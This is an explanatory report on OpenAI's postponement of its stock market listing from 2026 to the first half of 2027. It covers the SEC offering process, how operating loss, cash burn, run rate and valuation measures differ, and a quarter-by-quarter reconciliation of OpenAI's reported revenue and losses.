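# OpenAI's postponed stock market listing and the gap between its expenses and revenue

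## OpenAI, public offerings and the terms used in its accounts

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. During 2026 it prepared to sell shares to the public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) planned for before the end of the year. In September, however, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told *Fortune*, "I would say not 2026" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was still spending far more than it earned. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure cited by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026). *OpenAI will go public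 in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that losses were widening. OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, went public on 19 November.

Private companies in the United States do not have to publish their accounts, and OpenAI has not. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from reporters who saw or heard about documents the company showed to investors. Outsiders cannot check those numbers against a published audit, and press reports often compare measures that sound alike but differ a great deal.

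### A corporation under a foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and in October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation can sell shares and make profits like any other, but its directors must weigh shareholders' returns against a public purpose written into its charter and the interests of other people its conduct affects. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors. It held about 26 percent of the shares at the time of the change.

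Unless the terms change first, someone who bought shares in an OpenAI IPO would therefore own part of a company whose board is appointed by a charity. In *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市*, the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 lists this unusual structure and market swings among the reasons for waiting.

OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, business licences and developers, who pay by use when their software calls its models. In early 2026 it also began testing advertisements. Individual subscribers supplied most of the revenue in the first years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the company's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that most of it now came from business customers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

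### How a US offering proceeds

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal regulator of the securities markets. The SEC's *Going Public* explains that a company may not sell shares in a public offering until SEC staff declare its registration statement "effective".

The SEC's guide *How do I know when I am ready* advises companies planning to go public to line up banks, lawyers and accountants first. It warns that the process can take several months or longer and that a company should check whether it has enough cash to last through it. The banks, or underwriters, manage the offering and sell the shares, typically for a percentage of the price.

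Next the company drafts its registration statement, usually on a form called the S-1. It can submit the draft confidentially, so that the regulator reads it before the public does. The SEC opened this route to companies of every size in July 2017, under its *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017). Since March 2025, the first draft has not had to name the banks, so a company can start the review while still negotiating with them, according to *SEC Expands Nonpublic Review Process for All Companies Intending to Issue Securities*, by the law firm Hunton. OpenAI submitted its draft in June 2026.

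SEC staff then send questions, and the company answers them and revises the document. According to the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin*, a guide for prospective IPO investors, staff look for disclosures that conflict with the rules or are unclear. They do not judge whether the shares are worth buying, and the company and others who prepared the document remain responsible for its accuracy.

When the company decides to go ahead, it publicly files the S-1 and its earlier confidential drafts. At least 15 days must then pass before the roadshow, the round of meetings in which managers and banks pitch the shares to large investors, so that everyone else has time to read the filing. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which covers the business, the risks, the lawsuits, the planned use of the money and the audited accounts. Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion need only two years of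 audited accounts. OpenAI took in more than five times that amount in a single quarter, so it would need three. For a listing well into 2027, those years would probably be 2024 to 2026, so buyers would see the full 2026 loss.

During the roadshow, the banks build an order book, which lists how many shares each investor wants and at what price. They use it to recommend an offering price, and the company makes the final decision. A higher price brings the company more money and the banks a larger fee, but the banks also have to please the clients who buy the shares, and those clients like the price to jump on the first day of trading. After SEC staff declare the registration effective and the company sets the price, the shares go mostly to institutions and wealthy clients, and trading begins on an exchange.

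A newly listed company's share price can be misleadingly high on the first day. Generally only the shares from the offering can trade, so strong demand meets a small supply, and the underwriters may buy shares to hold the price up. Founders, employees and early investors have usually signed a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set time, typically 180 days. When it expires, many shares can reach the market at once, and the price may fall.

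Until a company files publicly for a stock market listing, its draft is reviewed confidentially and it can delay or withdraw "without public scrutiny", in the words of the accounting firm Deloitte's *D.9 Proxy/Registration Statement Filing and Review Process*. It still has to pay its lawyers and auditors, and the accounts in the draft go out of date. Stopping costs almost nothing only if the company has not yet hired them. It can also withdraw after the public filing, but competitors and customers will have read its accounts. Once it has sold shares, it has outside shareholders and cannot simply undo the sale.

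OpenAI postponed its listing while the process was still confidential, with a draft at the SEC but no public S-1. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* notes that the company had disclosed the submission itself. This gave up some of the confidentiality, because outsiders could see the listing date change, though they could not see the accounts.

### What a listing gives and what it demands

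The most obvious benefit of an IPO is cash. Most large IPOs consist only of new shares, so the proceeds go to the company. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that a listing was a milestone and another form of financing, and that the money raised in March left the company plenty of room, 金融界 reported, citing a CNBC story.

A listing also makes the shares easy to sell, so an engineer weighing a job offer, or a start-up's owner weighing a takeover, can treat them as something close to money. Shares in a private company are harder to turn into cash, and their holders often need the company's permission to sell. Morningstar adds that business customers may trust a supplier more when they can read its accounts regularly. Listing also gives early investors a way to sell their stakes. By Garfinkle's count, investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI.

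In return, the company must file audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter, and disclose certain major events as they happen. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026), but quarterly reports are still required unless the SEC adopts the change. Auditors must eventually test the internal controls of a company this large as well as its accounts. The company also faces more legal risk, because investors can sue it, its directors and the banks over a false or misleading statement in a prospectus. A slide shown to a private investor gets far less scrutiny.

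### Loss, burn and run rate

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue over a period. Operating margin is the operating profit or loss divided by revenue, so it is negative when a company has an operating loss. An adjusted operating loss leaves out some costs, which the company chooses. OpenAI leaves out the pay that staff receive in shares. Cash burn is how much more cash a company uses than its business brings in over a period. Annualized revenue, also called run rate, is revenue from a recent short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year.

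A hypothetical software company shows how much these figures can differ. Its customers pay $8 million in April, $10 million in May and $12 million in June, for a quarterly total of $30 million. Its running costs for the quarter are $50 million, made up of $35 million in cash for salaries, rent and electricity, $10 million in shares given to staff, and $5 million in depreciation, which is the quarter's portion of the price of servers bought in earlier years. The company also pays $18 million in cash for new servers, whose price it will add to its costs gradually over later years.

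| Measure | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | 50 − 30 | 20 |
| Adjusted operating loss, without share pay | 40 − 30 | 10 |
| Cash burn | 35 + 18 − 30 | 23 |
| Annualized revenue, from June | 12 × 12 | 144 |

A friendly reporter could accurately write that this company lost $10 million and has revenue of $144 million, while a hostile one could just as accurately write that it burned $23 million in a quarter when it had $30 million in revenue. The operating margin is minus 67 percent, or minus 33 percent on the adjusted loss. Share pay uses no cash, but it reduces each existing owner's stake in the company. Money from investors does not reduce the burn. If the company had sold $40 million of new shares that quarter, its bank balance would have risen by $17 million, but its burn would still have been $23 million.

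The same gap between measures appears in reporting on OpenAI. Alongside the $6.7 billion of second-quarter revenue, 金融界 gives an annualized figure of more than $40 billion, citing CNBC. Four quarters at $6.7 billion would total $26.8 billion. Growth can account for most of the difference. Friar told staff on 19 August that annualized revenue had risen 35 percent since the third quarter began. If the $40 billion figure dates from about then, annualized revenue was roughly $30 billion at the end of June. That is about what one would expect at the end of a quarter in which sales were rising and averaged $26.8 billion a year. Anthropic's figures show a similar gap. It reported preliminary second-quarter revenue of $11.5 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year, and annualized revenue of $65 billion at the end of July.

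A run rate can be honestly calculated and still include money that nobody has yet paid. In October, the headline of Dina's *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (2026) described revenue as nearing $70 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2026 was about $12.4 billion, based on second-quarter revenue and its 18 percent growth over the first quarter, so the $70 billion has to be a run rate or a forecast.

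The technology site Radar Digital, in *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), put OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's. This ratio is meaningful only if both losses include the same costs. In the invented company, for example, leaving out share pay halves the loss. The ratio also becomes very large when the smaller loss is close to zero, even if the larger loss stays the same. It does not measure how OpenAI's spending compares with its own revenue.

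### What a valuation measures

In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in committed capital, which is money that investors have promised but may provide later or only under certain conditions. The round gave the company a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new investment. Subtracting the $122 billion gives the pre-money valuation of $730 billion, the value OpenAI and its investors agreed the company had before the deal.

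The new investors' share of the company is the new money divided by the post-money valuation, 122 / 852, or about 14.3 percent if all the promised money arrives. Dividing by the pre-money valuation would give 16.7 percent, which is wrong because it leaves out the new cash, which also belongs to the company once it arrives.

Mixing pre-money and post-money valuations also distorts comparisons over time. In September OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, "not including the money raised", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). The comparable pre-money figure from March is $730 billion, so OpenAI was seeking to nearly double its valuation in six months. Using the more familiar post-money figure of $852 billion would understate the increase as 64 percent. The company later lowered its target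 valuation to $1.25 trillion.

Both kinds of valuation come from multiplying the price of the newest shares, which a handful of investors negotiated, by the total number of shares, including older ones that may carry weaker rights. Neither means that anyone has offered to buy the whole company at that price. On an exchange, buyers and sellers set a new price every trading day, and the SEC bulletin cautions that even an IPO's offering price may have little relation to the price at which the shares then trade.

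## How the listing date moved from late 2026 to the first half of 2027

Anonymous sources began telling reporters in October 2025 that OpenAI would list in 2026. The company never announced this and declined to give any date. Some of the later dates came from executives, in public or in leaked remarks to staff.

| Date | Timing given | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2027, or around late 2026 | Unnamed people, through the press |
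| January 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Press report |
| 8 June 2026 | No date | OpenAI, in writing |
| 8 June 2026 | As soon as the autumn | Unnamed people, through the press |
| By 10 June 2026 | Within the next year | Altman's remarks to staff, reported second-hand |
| 25 June 2026 | Leaning towards 2027 | Three unnamed people, through the press |
| 19 August 2026 | 2027, if not sooner | Friar's remarks to staff, relayed by two unnamed people |
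| 11 September 2026 | Not 2026 | Altman, on the record |
| October 2026 | Early 2027 | Press reports |
| 4 November 2026 | Ready in 2027 | Brockman, on the record |
| 1 December 2026 | First half of 2027 | Press reports |

### The 2026 target

Reuters' *OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1t valuation* (2025) reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was considering filing with the regulator as soon as the second half of 2026. It cited three people familiar with the matter, who cautioned that the talks were at an early stage. According to a summary of the report by the payments news site PYMNTS, *OpenAI Mulling $1 Trillion IPO as AI Costs Compound*, Reuters' sources said that Friar, the finance chief, had told some associates the company was aiming to list in 2027, while some advisers predicted a listing around late 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that an IPO was not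 the company's focus and that "we could not possibly have set a date".

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, was already giving associates a 2027 date for the listing in 2025. The move to the first half of 2027 is a delay from the advisers' date of late 2026, which later became the working target, but so far the listing is still on the schedule Friar described.

The "second half of 2026" date that Reuters reported was also for filing, which comes months before a listing. OpenAI submitted its draft in early June 2026, so unless Reuters' sources meant the public filing, the company filed slightly early even though the listing was delayed.

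By January 2026 the press expected OpenAI to list at the end of the year. Fortune (2026), relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the company as racing towards an IPO in the fourth quarter. It had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks and hired new finance executives to prepare. OpenAI did not immediately respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment.

OpenAI first addressed the timing in writing on 8 June, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The company said it was announcing the submission because it expected the news to leak. It added, "We have not decided on timing yet", and warned that a listing might be "a while" off because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. It also wanted the option of going public sooner. The announcement cites Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement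 itself counting as an offer of shares. The rule restricts what such a notice may contain but allows the expected timing, so it did not prevent OpenAI from giving a date.

Bloomberg's story that day, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026), included the official refusal to give a date. It also cited people familiar with the matter, who said OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley on a potential listing "as soon as in the fall". The refusal and the sources' account are compatible, because "as soon as" gives the earliest date the sources thought possible, and a company can ask its banks to prepare for autumn without deciding to go ahead.

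An autumn listing was realistic. Anthropic submitted its draft about a week before OpenAI announced its own, and Anthropic's shares began trading some 24 weeks later, on 19 November. At the same pace, OpenAI would have listed in the last week of November. To list in the third quarter, it would have had to finish the process in about 16 weeks.

Altman gave employees a looser date at about the same time. He reportedly told them that OpenAI could go public within the next year, though rapid progress towards AI that improves itself might lead the company to wait, according to *OpenAI IPO*, an article on the investor site Stocktwits (Bhowmik, 2026). That window ran to June 2027, so it included the first half of 2027, the period named in December. Altman gave staff this window before any newspaper had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027.

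### From "leaning" to "not 2026"

On 25 June *The New York Times* reported, citing three people involved in the discussions, that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. The company had aimed for the third or fourth quarter of 2026 and had already hired bankers and lawyers, according to *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion*, a summary on the German technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI's advisers had offered Altman a choice between a lower price in 2026 and a later date.

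News organizations that repeated the story used verbs of different strength, but in every version OpenAI had yet to decide. trend.at's *OpenAI neigt zu Verschiebung des Börsengangs auf 2027* (2026), an Austrian agency report, said OpenAI was leaning toward a delay. The Reuters version, published by DZRH News as *OpenAI leans toward waiting until next year for IPO, NYT reports* (2026), said it was "considering holding off". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI was considering a delay until 2027, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Bloomberg's report may not be independent confirmation, because Bloomberg and the New York Times may have talked to the same few people.

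The Decoder reported that shares in SoftBank, a Japanese group and one of OpenAI's largest backers, nonetheless fell 13 percent in a day, their steepest drop since August 2024. Shareholders had evidently counted on a 2026 listing that OpenAI had never promised. In July the market data firm PitchBook (2026) still described OpenAI as having "committed to no date", and nobody had confirmed a new timeline.

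Friar gave staff a firmer answer on 19 August, telling an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast. CNBC got the remarks from two people familiar with them. Friar was speaking privately to employees, so Dina went too far in writing that the comment put the timing "on the record". OpenAI did not immediately reply when asked about the remarks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026).

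She also gave an outer limit more than a target. OpenAI could have listed on any day between the meeting and 31 December 2027, a span of more than 16 months, and she would have been right. Eight weeks after the *New York Times* report, she was still telling her staff that a 2026 listing was possible if "our business continues to inflect", as PYMNTS quotes her, by which she presumably meant if growth kept speeding up.

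Altman ruled out a 2026 listing in a *Fortune* interview on 11 September, saying "not 2026". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) calls the remark the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list that year. Altman's stated reason was AI safety. Friar's growth condition had not obviously failed, since three days earlier she had told a Goldman Sachs conference that annualized revenue rose 20 percent between June and July. OpenAI also still had time to list in 2026, as Anthropic did that November, unless the SEC's review of OpenAI's draft was going badly, which outsiders could not see.

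Altman ruled out an IPO in 2026 but didn't promise one in 2027. Estrada writes that it might come "in 2027 or later", while in the headline of Garfinkle's article about the same interview, the window is "pushed to 2027". The headline is a natural inference because Altman had been asked to choose between the two years, but Estrada's wording is closer to his answer.

By the end of September, reporters were treating the delay as settled. In a story carried by The Straits Times on 30 September, Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI had "pushed back its plans" for an IPO. Reports in June had used the more tentative words "leans" and "considering".

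### Early 2027, ready in 2027 and the first half of 2027

OpenAI had therefore moved the listing out of 2026 before October, when press reports began to mention early 2027. Friar had already told staff that it would be in 2027, so those reports narrowed the date within that year. At the start of October, Altman wanted to "get our feet under us" before an IPO, as Dina quoted him, but the remark gave no date. CNBC's story of 22 October on the company's fundraising noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when it would list, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026), a summary on a Chinese news site. Dina (2026) made the same point three days later in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*.

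In the October article, Dina also places Friar's August promise next to Altman's September interview and writes that Altman "said the timing was wrong". Altman had called it ill-advised to go public "right now", in September 2026. Friar's sentence allowed for a listing in 2026 but did not require one, so he had ruled out only her "if not sooner". A reader of the article could easily conclude that he had contradicted her promise.

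Brockman, the company's president, spoke on the record on 4 November at a *Wall Street Journal* technology conference in Napa, California. He said he believed OpenAI would be ready for a flotation in 2027, and answered yes when asked whether it could go public that year, Kitson reported. His remarks were about what OpenAI could do, which is a weaker claim than the October reports made.

A company is ready to list when its auditors have signed off its accounts, its finance department can produce reliable results every quarter and SEC staff have no more questions about the draft. To list, it also needs its directors' approval and investors willing to pay a price the directors will accept. OpenAI could be ready in February 2027 but wait until November because the market was poor. If it became ready only in September, Brockman would have been right, but a listing in early 2027 would have been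 impossible. His "yes" to the follow-up question does not show that OpenAI would list that year, because the question was whether it could. OpenAI seems to have allowed for a further delay. According to Kitson, it was raising money that autumn partly to strengthen its finances in case the 2027 flotation slipped.

On 1 December the *Financial Times* gave the first half of 2027 as the timing for the listing. EconoTimes reported the same timing that day as the company's own expectation, without citing an official or a document. It also described the timetable as a shift from 2026, which makes the change look more sudden than it was, because Altman had ruled out 2026 nearly twelve weeks earlier. The only new detail in December was which half of 2027 the company had in mind. On 2 December Radar Digital gave only the year.

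The most specific dates, "third or fourth quarter", "early 2027" and "first half of 2027", all came from anonymous sources in press reports. OpenAI and its executives have said publicly that they had not decided, that the listing would not be in 2026 and that they expected to be ready in 2027. The anonymously sourced June report that the company was leaning towards 2027 proved correct. The late 2026 target also came from anonymous sources and was probably accurate when they gave it, but the plan changed, so even an accurate report of OpenAI's plans may not predict what it will do.

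The December wording, "first half" of 2027, adds up to three months if the October sources meant the first quarter by "early", but no delay if they used the word loosely. The move from the second half of 2026 to the first half of 2027 is a delay of about six months, measured between the midpoints of the two periods, though the actual delay could be anything from a few weeks to almost a year.

Whether investors see OpenAI's full 2026 loss before buying shares would depend on the month it lists. Until about mid-February 2027, SEC rules let a company going public file audited accounts through the end of 2025 and unaudited figures for the first nine months of 2026, so OpenAI could list in January without disclosing its fourth-quarter results.

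Outsiders will get a few weeks' notice of the listing, because OpenAI must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before the roadshow, which usually lasts a week or two. For its shares to trade by 30 June 2027, it would have to publish the S-1 by about the first week of June, a year after it announced the confidential draft.

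## Why OpenAI's expenses exceed its revenue

OpenAI loses money mainly because developing new AI models costs more than customers pay for the existing ones. In 2025 it spent $19.2 billion on research and development and took in $13.1 billion in revenue. Both figures come from audited accounts that the technology writer Ed Zitron obtained in June 2026. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives the main figures for 2024 and 2025, which the *Financial Times* independently verified. The evidence for 2026 is weaker because it consists of press reports about what OpenAI told its investors.

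### Where the revenue comes from

Business customers, who now supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, doubled their spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brockman's remarks in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Total annualized revenue grew about 70 percent over the same three months. If business customers supplied just over half of the total at the end of September, they would have supplied about 43 percent at the end of June. "Business" presumably covers both company licences and developers' fees, which none of the reports on the third quarter separates.

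Consumers supply the rest, mostly through ChatGPT subscriptions. 金融界, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users. That implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users, more than a billion of whom pay nothing. Answering their questions still takes computing power, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) names them as one reason for the losses.

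OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February to earn money from its free users, and by August its annualized ad revenue was $1 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That was about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue at the time, or roughly a dollar a year for each free user.

Some of OpenAI's customers are also shareholders. According to Zitron, SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid $303 million. Together, these payments made up 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue that year.

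### The 2025 accounts

| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | 1.00 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 0.57 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 1.47 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.44 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.00 | 2.60 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 | 1.60 |

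Cost of revenue is the money a company spends to deliver what it sells. For OpenAI, that is mostly the computing needed to run finished models for customers. Research and development includes researchers' pay and the computing used to train models. Staff costs are spread across all four lines, so the table does not show how much OpenAI pays its employees in total.

Much of OpenAI's spending in 2025 was on computing from Microsoft, which owns a large stake in the company and received half of the $34 billion. Zitron lists $10.59 billion of this under research and development, which he believes was mostly for training, and $6.05 billion under cost of revenue, with much smaller sums under marketing and administration. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* calculates that Microsoft received 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue and 55 percent of its research and development spending.

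Part of that $6.05 billion may be Microsoft's contractual share of OpenAI's revenue, but the size of that share is unclear. A forum user called cyrano reposted a 2025 report that Microsoft had received $865.9 million under the arrangement from January to September of that year. The report assumed a 20 percent share and inferred that OpenAI's revenue had been at least $4.3 billion. To reach the audited $13.07 billion, OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion in the last three months, when it was making about $2 billion a month. So the payments in that report probably covered only part of OpenAI's revenue, or the percentage was lower. A full 20 percent of 2025 revenue would have been $2.6 billion.

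OpenAI would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research or training. It had $5.6 billion left after paying to deliver its products, but it spent $7.3 billion on marketing and administration. A common defence of AI companies, that they make money on existing models and lose it only on building new ones, was therefore not quite true of OpenAI that year. However, $1.7 billion is small next to its total loss of $20.9 billion, and the company could probably have cut its marketing too if it had stopped competing on new models.

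The cost of running the models is less certain than the table suggests. The accounts imply a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of revenue, of 43 percent. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives 33 percent and puts the cost of running models in 2025 at $8.4 billion, more than the entire cost of revenue in the accounts. Sacra's figure must include computing that the accounts record elsewhere. A likely example is answering free users' questions, which OpenAI could count as a marketing expense.

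On either measure, running the models does not explain most of the loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports that gross margin rose from 33 to 39 percent, which means the cost of delivering a dollar's worth of service fell from 67 cents to 61. At that margin, OpenAI spent about $3.5 billion on delivering its products in the first quarter of 2026, out of total costs of $15 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports* argues that growth has not helped OpenAI because its product gets more expensive to deliver as more people use it. Total delivery costs do rise with use, but they have been rising more slowly than sales.

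OpenAI's costs rose by $21.5 billion in 2025, while its revenue rose by $9.4 billion. *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports that costs rose faster than revenue, which is true in dollars but not in percentage terms. Revenue grew to 3.5 times its 2024 level, and costs grew to 2.7 times theirs. The operating loss more than doubled, but it fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue. OpenAI also beat its $10 billion revenue target for the year, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

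### From the operating loss to the net loss

Headlines about the leak mostly used a larger figure, a net loss of $38.5 billion, which was almost eight times the $5.1 billion loss in 2024. Most of that increase did not come from changes in OpenAI's spending or sales.

Before the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI's investors held convertible interest rights, claims that could later turn into shares. US accounting rules treat such rights as something the company owes. When OpenAI became more valuable, so did the rights, and the company had to record the increase as a loss even though no money had moved. For example, if a company has promised an investor a tenth of itself and its value rises from $100 million to $150 million, the promised stake is worth $5 million more, and the company records a $5 million loss. OpenAI recorded a loss of $41.55 billion on its convertible interest rights and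 some warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price).

Adding the operating loss of $20.92 billion brings that to $62.5 billion. Interest and other small items reduced it to a net loss of $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $21.8 billion of this loss to other owners of businesses within its group, which left $38.53 billion for the company itself. This is ordinary practice. When a company controls a business that other people partly own, its accounts include all of that business's loss and then state how much of it falls on the other owners. Zitron finds a similar step in the 2024 accounts puzzling and describes it as a removal of costs, but it doesn't remove any.

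The *Financial Times* put the 2025 loss at $8 billion, excluding the restructuring charges and other non-cash items, according to Asianet Newsable. Reported losses for the year therefore include $8 billion, $21 billion, $39 billion and $60 billion, all from the same accounts. The operating loss of $20.9 billion is the best of these for judging the business because it covers running costs, including share pay, but excludes the revaluation of investors' rights.

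### The first three quarters of 2026

Several outlets reported that OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion. The $3.7 billion is cash burn, not a loss, so comparing it with the later quarterly losses of more than $10 billion overstates how quickly OpenAI's finances worsened. Dey (2026), in *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports*, describes it as money the company burned through. The Decoder, citing the same report by The Information, an American technology news site, gives an operating loss of $9.3 billion for that quarter.

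The Decoder's headline *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned* is misleading, because the $1.22 is an operating loss rather than cash burned. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based compensation, was minus 122 percent, a loss of $1.22 per dollar of revenue. Its cash burn was 65 cents per dollar of revenue.

Share pay accounts for $2.3 billion of the difference between OpenAI's $9.3 billion loss and its $3.7 billion cash burn. The rest must include other costs that OpenAI recorded in the quarter but did not pay in cash at the time. These usually include depreciation and unpaid bills. OpenAI owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of 2025, so its bills can count towards the loss well before it pays them.

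With the measures sorted out, the three quarters look like this:

| Billions of dollars, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 7.0 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −122% | −150% | −109% |
| Share pay and any other excluded costs | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | 9.3 | 12.3 | 13.5 |
| Total costs (revenue plus operating loss) | 15.0 | 19.0 | 23.5 |

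The figures for the first two quarters come from different reports but are consistent. Where's Your Ed At, Zitron's newsletter, used the first quarter's revenue and margin to calculate an adjusted loss of $6.95 billion. Adding $2.3 billion of share-based pay gives $9.25 billion, almost exactly the operating loss that The Information found in shareholder documents. For the second quarter, dividing the adjusted loss of $10.1 billion by 1.50 gives revenue of $6.7 billion, matching the *Wall Street Journal*'s August report. The third quarter's operating loss of $13.5 billion is the adjusted loss of $10.9 billion plus $2.6 billion of share-based pay, a *Journal* figure that 金融界 relays.

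OpenAI's loss grew from the second quarter to the third, whether or not share pay is included. Without share pay, it rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, the press reported in November. The second-quarter loss of $12.3 billion reported in August included share pay, so it is not comparable with the $10.9 billion figure.

In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI took in $22.4 billion and had an operating loss of $35.1 billion, two-thirds more than in all of 2025. First-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, hardly changed from the rate of about $2 billion a month at the end of 2025. Revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, while costs rose by $4 billion. In the third quarter, revenue grew almost 50 percent.

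Bloomberg attributed the jump to new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). 金融界 adds that some companies were looking for something cheaper than Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI moved resources to its coding agent, Codex, and dropped some other projects, including a video app.

Cutting prices to increase sales lowers the gross margin. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index in which prices for leading American models fell by almost 25 percent between mid-July and late summer. At OpenAI's first-quarter gross margin of 39 percent, a service that sells for a dollar costs 61 cents to deliver. If OpenAI cut its prices by 25 percent, that margin would fall to 19 percent unless computing also became cheaper, and the company would have to sell a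 third more to keep its revenue the same.

OpenAI's loss per dollar of revenue still fell, which suggests that the computing got cheaper or that research spending grew more slowly than sales. The third-quarter reports don't break down costs, so outsiders cannot tell which. The second quarter was also unusually bad, so comparing against it exaggerates the improvement. From the first quarter to the third, the adjusted margin improved by only 13 percentage points, from minus 122 to minus 109 percent.

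### The dispute over annualized revenue

On 29 September the news site Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion, after growing more than 70 percent since the start of the third quarter (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*). On 8 October the *Financial Times* published a much lower figure. By its account, OpenAI had given investors a run rate of nearly $50 billion for late September. Technology shares fell that day, partly because of the difference between the two figures, according to 董, in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting.

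OpenAI's third-quarter revenue shows that its annualized revenue for September was $50 billion, as the company counts revenue, rather than $70 billion. Annualized revenue was about $30 billion at the end of June. If it rose steadily to $50 billion by the end of September, it averaged $40 billion, which gives $10 billion for the quarter, exactly what OpenAI reported in November. A steady rise to $70 billion would have brought in about $12.5 billion.

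The origin of the $70 billion figure is less clear, and every account of it relies on anonymous sources. The *Financial Times* traced it to OpenAI investors' attempts to compare the company directly with Anthropic. CNN's source said the figure had not come from OpenAI. The Information's source attributed it to an estimate by an unnamed investor, who had heard Friar, the finance chief, say that annualized revenue grew 70 percent from the end of June to the end of September. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects these accounts. But Reuters, in a story KSL carried as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, reported that OpenAI itself had indicated almost $70 billion to investors at a separate event.

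The disputed $70 billion figure may have come from an investor applying Friar's 70 percent growth rate to the wrong starting number. Growth of 70 percent from the June figure of $30 billion gives $51 billion, but the same growth from the figure widely reported since August, a little over $40 billion, gives about $70 billion. Nobody has published the investor's calculation, so this is a guess, but it would explain how OpenAI could seem to have "indicated" $70 billion at an event without anyone from the company having said it.

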